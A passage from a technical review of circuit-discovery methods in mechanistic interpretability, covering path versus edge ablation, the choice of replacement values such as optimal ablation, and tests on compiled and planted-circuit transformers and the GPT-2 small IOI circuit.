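To isolate a complete path, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the model so that no two paths share a component. Wherever several nodes read the same output, they give each node its own copy of the component that produced it and of everything that feeds into that component. They call the operation "Treeify" because the resulting graph is a tree. Each path through the original model now begins at its own copy of the input.

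Their example is a network with two layers and skip connections. The first layer computes $f_0(x)$ and adds it to $x$. The second applies $f_1$ to that sum and adds the result to it:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path. Giving every appearance its own label produces

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

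When all four arguments equal $x$, this is the original network. Suppose a researcher believes that both layers matter but that the second makes no use of the first layer's output. The argument $x_3$ labels the path from the input through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. To test the claim, the researcher sets $x_3$ to a corrupted input, leaves the other three arguments clean, and checks whether the output changes. Ablating either layer as a node could not test this claim, because it would also remove a contribution that the researcher believes is important.

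Edge ablation can test it, though. Cutting the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ and supplying the corrupted value $f_0(x_3)$ gives the same formula. *How To Do Patching Fast* notes that, in general, cutting an edge is equivalent to corrupting every path that uses it. A researcher needs the copied graph only to treat some of those paths differently from others.

Edge ablation can sometimes corrupt a single path even when other paths pass through the same node. Suppose that heads 0.0 and 0.1 feed an MLP block, which feeds heads 1.0 and 1.1, and that a researcher wants to corrupt only the path from the input through head 0.0, the MLP block and head 1.0 to the output. Cutting the edge from head 0.0 to the MLP block would also affect head 1.1, which reads from the same block. Instead, the researcher can run the model on the corrupted prompt, keep the four edges of the path, and put clean values into all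 the others. The MLP block then computes its output from the corrupted signal of head 0.0, but head 1.1 receives the block's stored clean output.

Edge ablation fails if the researcher wants to corrupt two paths that share an MLP block, one from head 0.0 to head 1.0 and the other from head 0.1 to head 1.1. Head 1.0 should receive the block's output with only head 0.0 corrupted, and head 1.1 should receive its output with only head 0.1 corrupted. A single run evaluates the block once, so it cannot produce both outputs. According to *How To Do Patching Fast*, edge ablation can express any hypothesis in the copied graph for which all copies of a node receive the same input.

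Separate copies give complete control over paths, but their number grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a signal can skip the attention heads or enter one through any of 36 slots, and can then skip or pass through the MLP block. That makes 37 × 2 = 74 options per layer and $74^{12}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$, paths through the model. The same graph has 32,491 edges. Separating token positions would increase the number of paths further. A specific hypothesis may need only a few distinct copies, since all paths with the same input can share their computation, but searching over arbitrary sets of paths is infeasible.

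Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues relate their method to Judea Pearl's "path-specific effect", which measures how much of a cause's influence travels along chosen routes. Causal scrubbing, a test from 2022, also relies on the copied graph. It replaces activations with values from other inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether the model's behavior is preserved. Miller and colleagues consider this a rigorous way to evaluate a circuit, but one that is often intractable, and they left it out of their experiments.

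## The value put in place of the removed input

A receiver adds up everything that reaches it, so when a researcher cuts an edge, some value has to replace the sender's output. Omitting that output is the same as setting it to zero. The choice of value has large effects. On the IOI task, replacing a component's output with zeros makes the typical component look nine times as important as replacing it with the most favorable constant. In one small compiled model, whether an edge counts as part of the circuit depends on the replacement value.

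### The candidates

Suppose that an edge carries $A_j(x)$, the output of node $A_j$ on the prompt $x$. Let $X'$ be another prompt from the same task, chosen at random without regard to $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the corrupted partner of $x$. Li and Janson compare these replacements:

| Method | Value in place of $A_j(x)$ | Depends on $x$? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | No |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[A_j(X')]$ | No |
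| Counterfactual mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[A_j(\pi(X'))]$ | No |
| Optimal ablation | $a_j^*$, the constant that gives the lowest average loss | No |
| Resample ablation | $A_j(X')$ | No |
| Counterfactual ablation | $A_j(\pi(x))$ | Yes |

The first four are constants. Resample ablation uses a different value on each run, but that value has no connection to the prompt under study. Li and Janson call a method a total ablation if its replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and a partial ablation otherwise. Counterfactual ablation is partial because $\pi(x)$ usually shares most of its words with $x$. An IOI prompt and its partner may mention the same store and the same drink, so the replacement still contains information about both. Adding random noise to a node's output is also partial, because the sum still includes the original output.

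Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" for replacing an input with its value from a paired corrupted prompt, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. Of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed, six took replacement values from another prompt, and the original IOI study used means.

Miller and colleagues also point out that means and resampled values remove only the information that varies across the task's prompts. Every IOI prompt is an English sentence about somebody giving something to somebody, so whatever a node contributes to all of them survives the replacement. That helps a researcher who wants to isolate the choice of name from general grammar. Zero ablation also removes this shared information, so it answers a broader question. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zeros to test whether benchmark performance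 survives the complete removal of a head, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the head in that sense.

### Zero and the mean

Zero is an arbitrary value for most components. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) ablated single edges in GPT-2 small with both zeros and means. They warn that zero can be a highly unusual output for a node, in which case it sends the receiver a strong and peculiar signal.

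How unusual a zero activation is depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaced the activations of the one percent of units most closely tied to a grammatical phenomenon, using zeros in one test and means in another, and correlated the resulting drops in accuracy. For five of the model families, including Llama and Mistral, the correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999, because their mean activations are so close to zero that the two replacements are almost the same. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose mean activations are often far from zero. The choice of replacement therefore matters most for GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence about circuits.

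Developers could make zero a meaningful replacement value by training with dropout, since the rest of the network would then learn to treat a zero as a missing input. Li and Janson considered this and saw two problems. Retraining produces a different model from the one under study, and dropout encourages a network to spread each computation over many components, which makes the computation harder to locate.

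The case for the mean is that it is the best guess at a value one cannot see. This holds exactly when the rest of the model is linear in the node's output and the loss is squared error. Suppose that the model's output is $mA_j(X) + b$, where $m$ and $b$ may vary from prompt to prompt but $m$ is independent of $A_j(X)$. Replacing $A_j(X)$ with a constant $a$ then gives an average loss of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[m^2(a - A_j(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[m^2]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(a-A_j(X))^2\big]$$

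which is smallest when $a$ is the mean of $A_j(X)$.

The mean can be a poor choice when the receiver is not linear. For example, a node might output −2 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the receiver might square its input. The receiver computes 4 every time, so the difference between prompts doesn't affect its result. But the node's mean output is 0, so mean ablation changes the result from 4 to 0, and a researcher would conclude that the edge matters. Replacing the node's output with a constant 2, or with its value on a random prompt, would leave the result at 4.

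### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson distinguish two reasons why a replacement can raise the loss. The first is deletion, in which the model loses the information about the prompt that the node supplied. Only this effect reflects what the node was contributing. The second, which they call spoofing, is that the replacement inserts misleading information. The model may then respond as if it had received another prompt, or the replacement may conflict with the signals on the remaining edges and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

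They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. It predicts $(1, 0)$ for $x$ and $(0, 1)$ for $x'$. A model that had only lost the component's information should predict $(0.5, 0.5)$, for a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. (They print this as $\log 0.5$, which is negative.) If a researcher instead inserts the component's value for $x'$ while the model runs on $x$, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer, and the KL divergence is infinite.

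The methods are easier to compare on a less extreme classifier. Suppose it predicts $(0.9, 0.1)$ for $x$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ for $x'$, the two inputs are equally common, and some value of the component makes it predict $(0.5, 0.5)$.

| Replacement | Prediction on $x$ | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral constant | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.37 |
| Value from a random input | (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), equally often | 0.88 |
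| Value from the other input | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.76 |

The value from the other input gives the highest loss, even though it removes no information about the original input. The component has its value for $x'$ only when the input is $x$, so that value still identifies the input. The loss therefore does not measure how much information the replacement removed.

Corrupted prompts with no right answer, such as the IOI prompts with three different names, are less likely to push the model toward a wrong one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, deliberately uses paired prompts that push the model toward the opposite answer, and counts a circuit as successful if replacing everything outside it barely changes the prediction. It cites the argument that, with such replacements, a component only takes values it would produce on a real prompt. This excludes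 the impossible 0 in the squaring example, but a realistic value can still contradict the signals on other edges.

### Why the optimal constant gives the lowest loss

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component? Their answer is optimal ablation, which replaces the node's output with

$$a_j^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathcal L\big(\mathcal M_{A_j}(X,a),\,\mathcal M(X)\big)$$

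where $\mathcal M_{A_j}(X,a)$ is the model's prediction when $a$ replaces the output of $A_j$. The ablation loss gap $\Delta$ is the loss of the ablated model minus that of the full model. Since both are compared with the full model's own predictions, the second term is zero under KL divergence, and the gap for optimal ablation is $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}} = g(a_j^*)$.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap. The proof takes three steps:

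1. A total ablation replaces the node's output with some value $R$, possibly random, that is independent of the prompt $X$.
2. Fix a possible value $R = a$. Because of the independence, knowing $R$ says nothing about which prompt the model has received, so the average loss given $R = a$ is exactly $g(a)$.
3. Averaging over all values of $R$ gives $\Delta = \mathbb{E}_R[g(R)]$. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value it includes, so $\Delta \ge g(a_j^*) = \Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$.

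The same argument applies to any set of edges if $a$ stands for all their replacement values together. The second step does not hold for counterfactual ablation, because its replacement values carry information about the prompt, so its loss could in principle be lower.

Optimal ablation minimizes loss by design, so a low loss is not by itself evidence for the method. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove all of a node's information about the prompt, as does optimal ablation, so any additional loss under those three methods cannot come from missing information. Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing. They do not claim that optimal ablation eliminates spoofing. If every possible output of a node signals something definite, no value is neutral.

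There is no formula for $a_j^*$. Li and Janson start with the node's mean and improve it by gradient descent, so the fitted constant only approximates the best one.

### One constant per node

Li and Janson use one constant per node, which keeps node ablation equivalent to cutting all of a node's outgoing edges and also greatly reduces the number of values to fit. In GPT-2 small, an attention head computes 64 numbers at each position, which its output matrix expands to 768, while an MLP block and the input embedding each supply 768 numbers directly. One constant for each of these nodes requires 19,200 numbers in total, compared with about 4.1 million for one constant on each of the 32,491 edges.

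Fitting a head's constant before the expansion to 768 numbers also restricts the constant to directions the head can write in. A constant fitted after the expansion could add a signal to the residual stream that the head could never produce.

The earlier three-node network, in which $B$ computes $\max(0, A-1)$ and the output is $3B - 1.5A$, confirms their suspicion that separate constants could let the ablated model compute more. If both edges from $A$ carry the same constant, the lowest possible output is −1.5, which occurs when the constant is 1. With separate constants, a researcher could send 1 to $B$ and 10 to the output node, which gives −15. A search over separate constants could therefore exploit behavior that the original network cannot produce for any value of $A$.

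### Token positions

A node has an output at every token position, so an ablation also has to specify what to do at each position. Li and Janson don't replace the output at the first position. They begin every prompt with the same padding token, and because a position in the transformer can't attend to later tokens, everything computed at the first position is identical for all prompts. Replacing the output there would remove no information, but it might disrupt the model, since attention heads may attend to the first position when no other token is relevant.

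Prompts of different lengths cause a problem at late token positions. If only one prompt in the dataset reaches the twentieth token, the mean output at that position is that prompt's output, so mean ablation would reveal which prompt it was. In their tests of single components, Li and Janson therefore pool all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onward. Each earlier position has its own mean and its own optimal constant.

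The circuit experiments simplify further by using one fitted constant per node for all positions after the first. This puts optimal ablation at a disadvantage, because mean ablation still has a separate value for each early position. The proof assumes that the optimal constant can take any value its competitors can, so it doesn't cover this comparison, and the lower losses reported for optimal ablation on circuits are an experimental result.

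Resampled and counterfactual values depend much more on position. The program replaces a node's output at the fifth token with its output at the fifth token of another prompt, which makes sense only if the two prompts have corresponding words there. Greater-Than uses a single sentence template, so two random prompts differ only in a noun and the years. IOI has several templates, and two random prompts may differ at nearly every position. Accordingly, in circuits that Li and Janson found for IOI, resample ablation gave a KL divergence of 1.78 and counterfactual ablation gave 0.19, while the figures for Greater-Than were 0.056 and 0.021.

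For many tasks, no corresponding partner exists. Inserting "not" into "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one position. Swapping two steps in a set of directions, or misspelling a word so that it splits into more tokens, also misaligns the tokens. Li and Janson think researchers need a replacement that ignores position to study ordinary text and not only sentences built from templates. Zeros and suitably pooled means also ignore position.

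### How much the replacement changes the results on IOI

Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, one whole node at a time, using each of the six replacement values.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
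| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the median component's loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation. Optimal ablation also gives the ranking of components closest to counterfactual ablation's. Li and Janson count this in favor of optimal ablation because they consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier method when good pairs exist.

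Counterfactual and optimal ablation have similar gaps for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large for counterfactual ablation. Nearly all of that difference must come from half of the components. In a conference presentation, Li and Janson stressed that counterfactual ablation gives a higher loss than optimal ablation even though it removes less information. They took this as evidence that most of the loss is due to spoofing.

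The pattern is similar for edges. Li and Janson used their own gradient-based algorithm to search for circuits separately under each replacement. At 1,000 edges, the IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32 percent lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resample ablation. The differences were larger for smaller circuits.

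The replacement value also affects how good hand-found circuits appear. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit with as many edges as the hand-found one had a loss 29 percent lower on IOI and 42 percent lower on Greater-Than. Under the other replacements, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones and losses 84 to 85 percent lower on IOI and 70 to 84 percent lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson argue that careful manual analysis probably identified the important components, so a measure that makes the hand-found circuits look this poor is probably distorted by spoofing. This argument holds only to the extent that the manual analysis missed little.

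### Whether a fitted constant can awaken unused mechanisms

A constant chosen to make the ablated model succeed might not only remove information but also switch on a mechanism the full model does not use for the task. The resulting circuit would then match the model's predictions by a different method, and a researcher would mistake it for an explanation. Li and Janson raise this objection themselves, and they also worry that fitting thousands of numbers could amount to retraining the model.

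They reply, partly on theoretical grounds, that constants add no new operations, so the ablated model can use only computations that were already there. They also think a model is unlikely to contain many dormant mechanisms able to perform a sufficiently complex task, because that would waste capacity. The IOI circuit gives some reason to doubt this second point. Its Backup Name Mover Heads take over much of the usual Name Movers' role when those heads are missing, so GPT-2 small does contain at least one substitute that is mostly inactive in normal runs.

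Li and Janson also tested whether fitted constants could make unrelated parts of the model produce a behavior. If so, they should do the same for circuits made of random edges. Li and Janson fitted constants to random circuits with 400 to 500 edges for IOI and 200 to 300 for Greater-Than. The random circuits had an average loss of 2.72 on IOI and 0.90 on Greater-Than, compared with 0.18 and 0.03 for the circuits their search had found. Both differences are many times the spread among the random circuits. They fitted these constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, but a smaller check suggested that further training would not have helped the random circuits much.

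This is good evidence against the retraining worry, since constants alone could not make arbitrary edges perform the task. It is weaker evidence against dormant mechanisms, because a random set of edges is unlikely to contain a complete backup route, while a search that selects edges and fits constants together could find one if it exists.

### Later tests of optimal ablation

Mueller and colleagues included optimal constants in their benchmark. They estimated each edge's importance with a fast gradient-based method, using paired, mean or optimal replacement values, and built circuits of many sizes from these estimates. Their score measures how far a circuit's task performance is from the full model's, averaged over those sizes, and zero is the best possible score.

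| Task and model | Paired prompt | Mean | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Paired values score best, and on GPT-2 small the optimal constant has no advantage over the mean. But Mueller and colleagues used paired values to score every circuit, which they acknowledge favors circuits found with paired values. They also fitted the constants beforehand, because fitting them together with the choice of edges required too much computation, so they did not test Li and Janson's full procedure. On a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, where the score depended only on finding the right edges, paired values scored lowest, at 0.73, compared with 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.78 for means. A perfect score is 1.

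Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. They also tested a four-layer model that completes Python documentation by naming a function's next argument, and that was wrong on 35 percent of prompts. For the hand-found circuits, these are the percentages of prompts on which circuit and model gave the same answer:

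| Replacement | IOI, model right | IOI, model wrong | Python, model right | Python, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5 | 15.2 | 77.1 | 35.8 |
| Paired prompt | 91.2 | 40.6 | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| Optimal constant | 100.0 | 10.0 | 81.6 | 42.5 |

With optimal constants, the IOI circuit matched virtually all of the model's correct answers but only a tenth of its errors, answering the other prompts the model got wrong correctly. This is probably because errors make up less than one percent of the prompts, so they hardly affect the average loss that the constants minimize. The circuit matched more of the model's errors with paired values, but some of those matches are due to chance, since IOI has only two possible answers and the circuit makes more mistakes overall.

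On the Python task, optimal constants improved both figures for the hand-found circuit. Compared with means, they raised agreement on errors for one of the three circuits that algorithms had found and lowered it for the other two. This comparison with means differs slightly from the one in Li and Janson's proof, because Zhang and colleagues computed separate IOI means for each sentence template and position. Those means depend on the prompt's template, so replacing inputs with them is not a total ablation.

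Zhang and colleagues also found that the IOI errors depend on heads outside the hand-found circuit. Under mean ablation, they restored head outputs at 63 selected combinations of head and position, which raised agreement on errors from 14 to 75 percent and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points. This qualifies the finding that the hand-found circuit is close to optimal for its size, because that may be true for the average prompt even if the circuit omits the parts of the model that explain its rare failures.

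The computation required also limits the method's use. The best constants depend on which other edges are missing, so an algorithm that tests edges one at a time would have to refit them for every candidate circuit. Mueller and colleagues found optimal ablation too slow for their larger models. *Thinking Sparks!* leaves it for future work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation, while acknowledging that zero is an arbitrary value to a model.

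## Tests on models whose circuit is known

The true circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small is unknown, so researchers who search for it can only compare their result with someone else's analysis. In a model built to follow a known algorithm, they can check every edge the search keeps. This stricter test gives the clearest evidence about what a node-level search misses.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

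*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of instruction. An elementwise instruction computes something at each token position separately, and Tracr compiles it into an MLP block. For each position, a select-aggregate instruction averages a value over a selected set of positions, and Tracr compiles it into an attention head. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. A researcher can therefore tell from the program which component uses which earlier output.

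X-Proportion, one of two programs that recur in this literature, reports at each position what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. It has three steps:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input "x a c x" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has two layers, numbered 0 and 1, each with one attention head and one MLP block. MLP 0 carries out step 1, and head 1.0 carries out steps 2 and 3. The other head and MLP block do nothing, and are present only because a transformer has to alternate attention and MLP blocks.

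This is the same graph as the two-layer toy model with 23 edges. Only ten of those edges join the four working nodes, and the program uses five of the ten:

| Edge | What the receiver uses | Needed under zero ablation | Needed under resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → MLP 0 | Which token is at each position | Yes | Yes |
| MLP 0 → head 1.0, value | The marks | Yes | Yes |
| Head 1.0 → output | The average | Yes | Yes |
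| Input → head 1.0, query | The current position | Yes | No |
| Input → head 1.0, key | The positions to choose from | Yes | No |
| The other five | Nothing | No | No |

The other program, Reverse, compiles to a three-layer model that outputs a list in reverse order.

### A reference circuit that did not match the ablation

Conmy and colleagues tried three search methods on both models. Their own, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), ablates edges one at a time. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which nodes to keep, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. To get edges from these two node-level methods, Conmy and colleagues kept every edge between two chosen nodes.

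Each method has a setting that controls how much it keeps. As a researcher loosens it, the method keeps more of the correct edges but also more of the wrong ones. Plotting the share of correct edges kept against the share of wrong edges kept gives a curve, and the area under it is the method's score. A score of 1 means that at some setting the method returns exactly the right circuit. Random ordering would score about 0.5, but Conmy and colleagues drew their curves pessimistically between the settings they tried, so scores can fall well below 0.5.

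| Method | Replacement | X-Proportion, edges | X-Proportion, nodes | Reverse, edges | Reverse, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Corrupted | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.312 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Corrupted | 0.525 | 0.818 | 0.193 | 0.375 |
| HISP | Corrupted | 0.679 | 0.909 | 0.577 | 0.750 |
| ACDC | Zero | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Zero | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
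| HISP | Zero | 0.679 | 0.909 | 0.577 | 0.750 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from corrupted prompts. This seems odd, because zero is usually the less reliable replacement.

Miller and colleagues traced the problem to the connection from the input to head 1.0. The head uses this connection only for positional information, which is the same in every prompt. Resample ablation therefore replaces the information with an identical copy, and the output does not change. Zero ablation removes it. Zeroing the input's contribution to either the query or the key makes all the attention scores equal, so the head averages over the whole sequence. For "x a c x", which the model reads with an extra start token in front, two of the five positions hold an x, so the output is 2/5 at every position instead of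 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

So there are two correct circuits, one with five edges for zero ablation and one with three for resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues judged their searches against the zero-ablation circuit even when the searches used corrupted values, so they counted it as an error when a search dropped edges that made no difference in its own experiments. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit instead, ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP all recovered it perfectly on both Reverse and X-Proportion. Which circuit is better depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

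This may not fully explain the original low scores. Conmy and colleagues say they randomized the position information in their corrupted inputs because the search would otherwise miss components that depend only on position. If they did so in every run, the edge from the input to head 1.0 should have mattered under corrupted values too. Miller and colleagues do not discuss this detail, but their result doesn't depend on it, since the errors disappeared when they changed the answer key.

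### Inferring edges from nodes

At the same time, Miller and colleagues also rewrote Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges directly, because the rule of keeping every edge between two chosen nodes can make the correct circuit impossible to find.

Suppose that a node-level search works perfectly on X-Proportion and keeps the input, MLP 0, head 1.0 and the output. The rule then adds all ten edges between them, of which five are superfluous under zero ablation and seven under resample ablation. One superfluous edge runs directly from the input to the output. The model needs both of these nodes, but the output uses only the average computed by head 1.0. No threshold on node scores can therefore remove this edge without also removing a node that the model needs. If each head counts as one node, the search would also return the same four nodes under both types of ablation, even though the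 circuit's edges differ.

Subnetwork Probing with zeros identified the nodes perfectly in both models, but its edge scores were only 0.829 and 0.801. ACDC, which tests the edges themselves, scored 1.000 on both counts. The gap therefore comes from the conversion from nodes to edges, not from a failure to find the important components.

Miller and colleagues also built a node version of ACDC and plotted node and edge versions of all three methods against the known circuit, using resample ablation. They report no scores for this comparison and draw no conclusion from it. On X-Proportion, at least, a node version that uses the conversion rule cannot recover the circuit perfectly, as the edge versions do, because it always includes the edge from input to output.

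Bhaskar and colleagues later tested Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, on the same two models and recovered both circuits exactly. They normally replace missing edges with values from a corrupted prompt, but here they used zeros, as Conmy and colleagues had, so that their ablation was consistent with the known circuits. Edge Pruning and the rewritten Subnetwork Probing both use gradients, so success on these models doesn't require testing every edge individually, as ACDC does.

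Two tiny programs are a weak test. Lindner and colleagues call evaluations on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Every variable in a compiled model has its own dimensions, which makes the model unusually easy to take apart, and a method might succeed only because of that. Compiled models also lack layer normalization and the interactions it creates between edges. A method that succeeds on X-Proportion may therefore still fail on GPT-2, although failure on X-Proportion does indicate a problem that needs explaining.

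### Planting a circuit by training

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training them to compress their variables into fewer dimensions. One compiled model sorted numbers by giving each possible target position its own dimension. After compression it still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store the target position as a single number instead. The program was no longer an exact description of the model, which the test requires.

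Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, took a different approach. They trained new transformers from scratch to respond to interventions as a known circuit would. Their training combines three demands:

- On an ordinary input, the network must give the right answer.
- If a program variable and the matching head or MLP block both take their values from a second input, the program and the network must still give the same output.
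- If a head or block outside the circuit takes its value from a second input, the output must not change.

They added the last requirement to an earlier method, under which components outside the planned circuit often affected the output. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks. For a model that performs the X-Proportion task, the KL divergence between the distribution of weights in one of its matrices and that of a normally trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

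InterpBench contains 86 such models, and Gupta and colleagues compared search methods on 16 of them. They tested both a node and an edge version of Subnetwork Probing, so theirs is the most direct comparison of the two approaches on planted circuits. They also tested edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, and EAP-IG, a refinement that averages gradients over several intermediate points. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen score for one method exceeds a randomly chosen score for the other, with ties counting as half.

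| Comparison | Chance that the first method scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge over node Subnetwork Probing | 0.645 | 0.016 |
| ACDC over node Subnetwork Probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC over edge Subnetwork Probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Node Subnetwork Probing over EAP | 0.844 | 0.0002 |

Moving from nodes to edges closed most of the gap between Subnetwork Probing and ACDC. Part of that improvement came from the scoring method, because Gupta and colleagues scored every method on edges and used the same conversion rule for the node version. The comparison shows that node scores are a poor way to choose edges, but not that the node version was worse at finding nodes.

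The last row of the table shows that edge-level methods do not always outperform node-level ones. EAP scores edges directly, but did much worse than the node version of Subnetwork Probing. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because training had continued until the models met all three demands perfectly. Inaccurate estimates for individual edges can therefore cause more error than converting node-level results to edges. EAP-IG, which improves the estimates, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

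### How firmly the planted circuits are known

The correct circuit is less certain in InterpBench than in Tracr. InterpBench takes its list of correct edges from the program, but Gupta and colleagues trained and checked the models by intervening only on whole nodes, never on single edges. They also didn't constrain how the models used each head's query, key and value, and they merged the three before scoring. InterpBench therefore can't test whether a search picks the right one of the three, which was the main issue in the X-Proportion case.

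As with X-Proportion, the circuit depends on the replacement value. Resampling a single node outside the circuit changed at most 9 percent of outputs in any of the 16 models, and usually none. In a model that compares the shares of opening and closing tokens so far, resampling any outside node had no measurable effect, but zeroing the median outside node changed 75 percent of outputs. This can happen because training penalizes outside nodes for varying with the input in ways that alter the answer, but still lets them supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on.

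Ablating all the outside nodes together hurt performance on some tasks, even when their activations were replaced with means. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 percent. On the X-Proportion task, no outputs were within 0.05 of the original, but 84 percent were within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues point out that so many replacements at once can push a network into states it never normally enters. Outside nodes may also be able to stand in for one another, which training on single swaps would not prevent. To discourage such backups in the 69 models they added later, they swapped a random subset of the outside nodes together, half of them on average.

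Researchers still use these models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses both Tracr and the 86 InterpBench models. But each InterpBench model is small and performs only one task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Tests on planted circuits can show whether a search method finds a known circuit, but not whether ordinary training produces circuits with such clear boundaries.

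A comparison on IOI gives some reason to doubt that results from planted circuits carry over to GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues planted a simplified IOI circuit in a six-layer model and measured how often resampling a node changed the answer. The rate was 48 to 100 percent for nodes in the circuit and at most 0.1 percent for the others. They repeated the measurement on GPT-2 small, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand and leaving out the first MLP block, which that analysis had not classified. The rate averaged 2.8 percent inside the circuit and 0.9 percent outside it, and some outside nodes had larger effects than some inside. Either the hand-found circuit is incomplete or GPT-2 small spreads the task over many partly redundant components. In both cases, a search on GPT-2 small has to choose a cutoff within a continuous range of effects, a problem that hardly arises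 in the planted model.

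## Published circuits and unwanted behavior tested by cutting edges

A published circuit is a specific claim that other researchers can test, even when the true circuit is unknown. They can ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behavior survives, or ablate the circuit and check whether the behavior disappears. In both experiments, the choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges determines which connections remain.

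### Two tests of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as 26 heads joined by connections they had traced with path patching. When they tested the whole circuit, however, they ablated nodes. They kept the 26 heads at the token positions where each head acts and replaced every other head output with its mean over prompts with three unrelated names. They computed the means separately for each sentence template, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a noun in another. They left the MLP blocks alone. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's value.

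This test leaves all connections among the 26 heads intact, including those that are not in the circuit. For example, the circuit's Previous Token Heads copy information about a token to the next position. In Wang and colleagues' account, these heads affect the answer through the Induction Heads and then the S-Inhibition Heads. That account doesn't include a direct connection from a Previous Token Head to a Name Mover Head, but the node test keeps it because both heads are in the circuit.

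Miller and colleagues repeated the test with edges, keeping only the connections that Wang and colleagues had specified and cutting all the others. Ablating a node is equivalent to cutting all its outgoing edges, so the edge test includes every cut in the node test and also removes the surplus connections among the 26 heads. Despite the extra cuts, the score rose substantially, and the median was well over 100 percent when the test respected the circuit's token positions. On balance, the surplus connections must therefore lower the logit difference.

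The earlier three-node network shows how this can happen. When $A$ is 4, $B$ is 3 and the output is $3B - 1.5A = 3$. Suppose a researcher claims that the circuit runs from $A$ through $B$ to the output. All three nodes are in this circuit, so the node test ablates nothing and gives a perfect score. The edge test zeroes the direct connection from $A$ to the output, which raises the output to 9 and gives a score of 300 percent.

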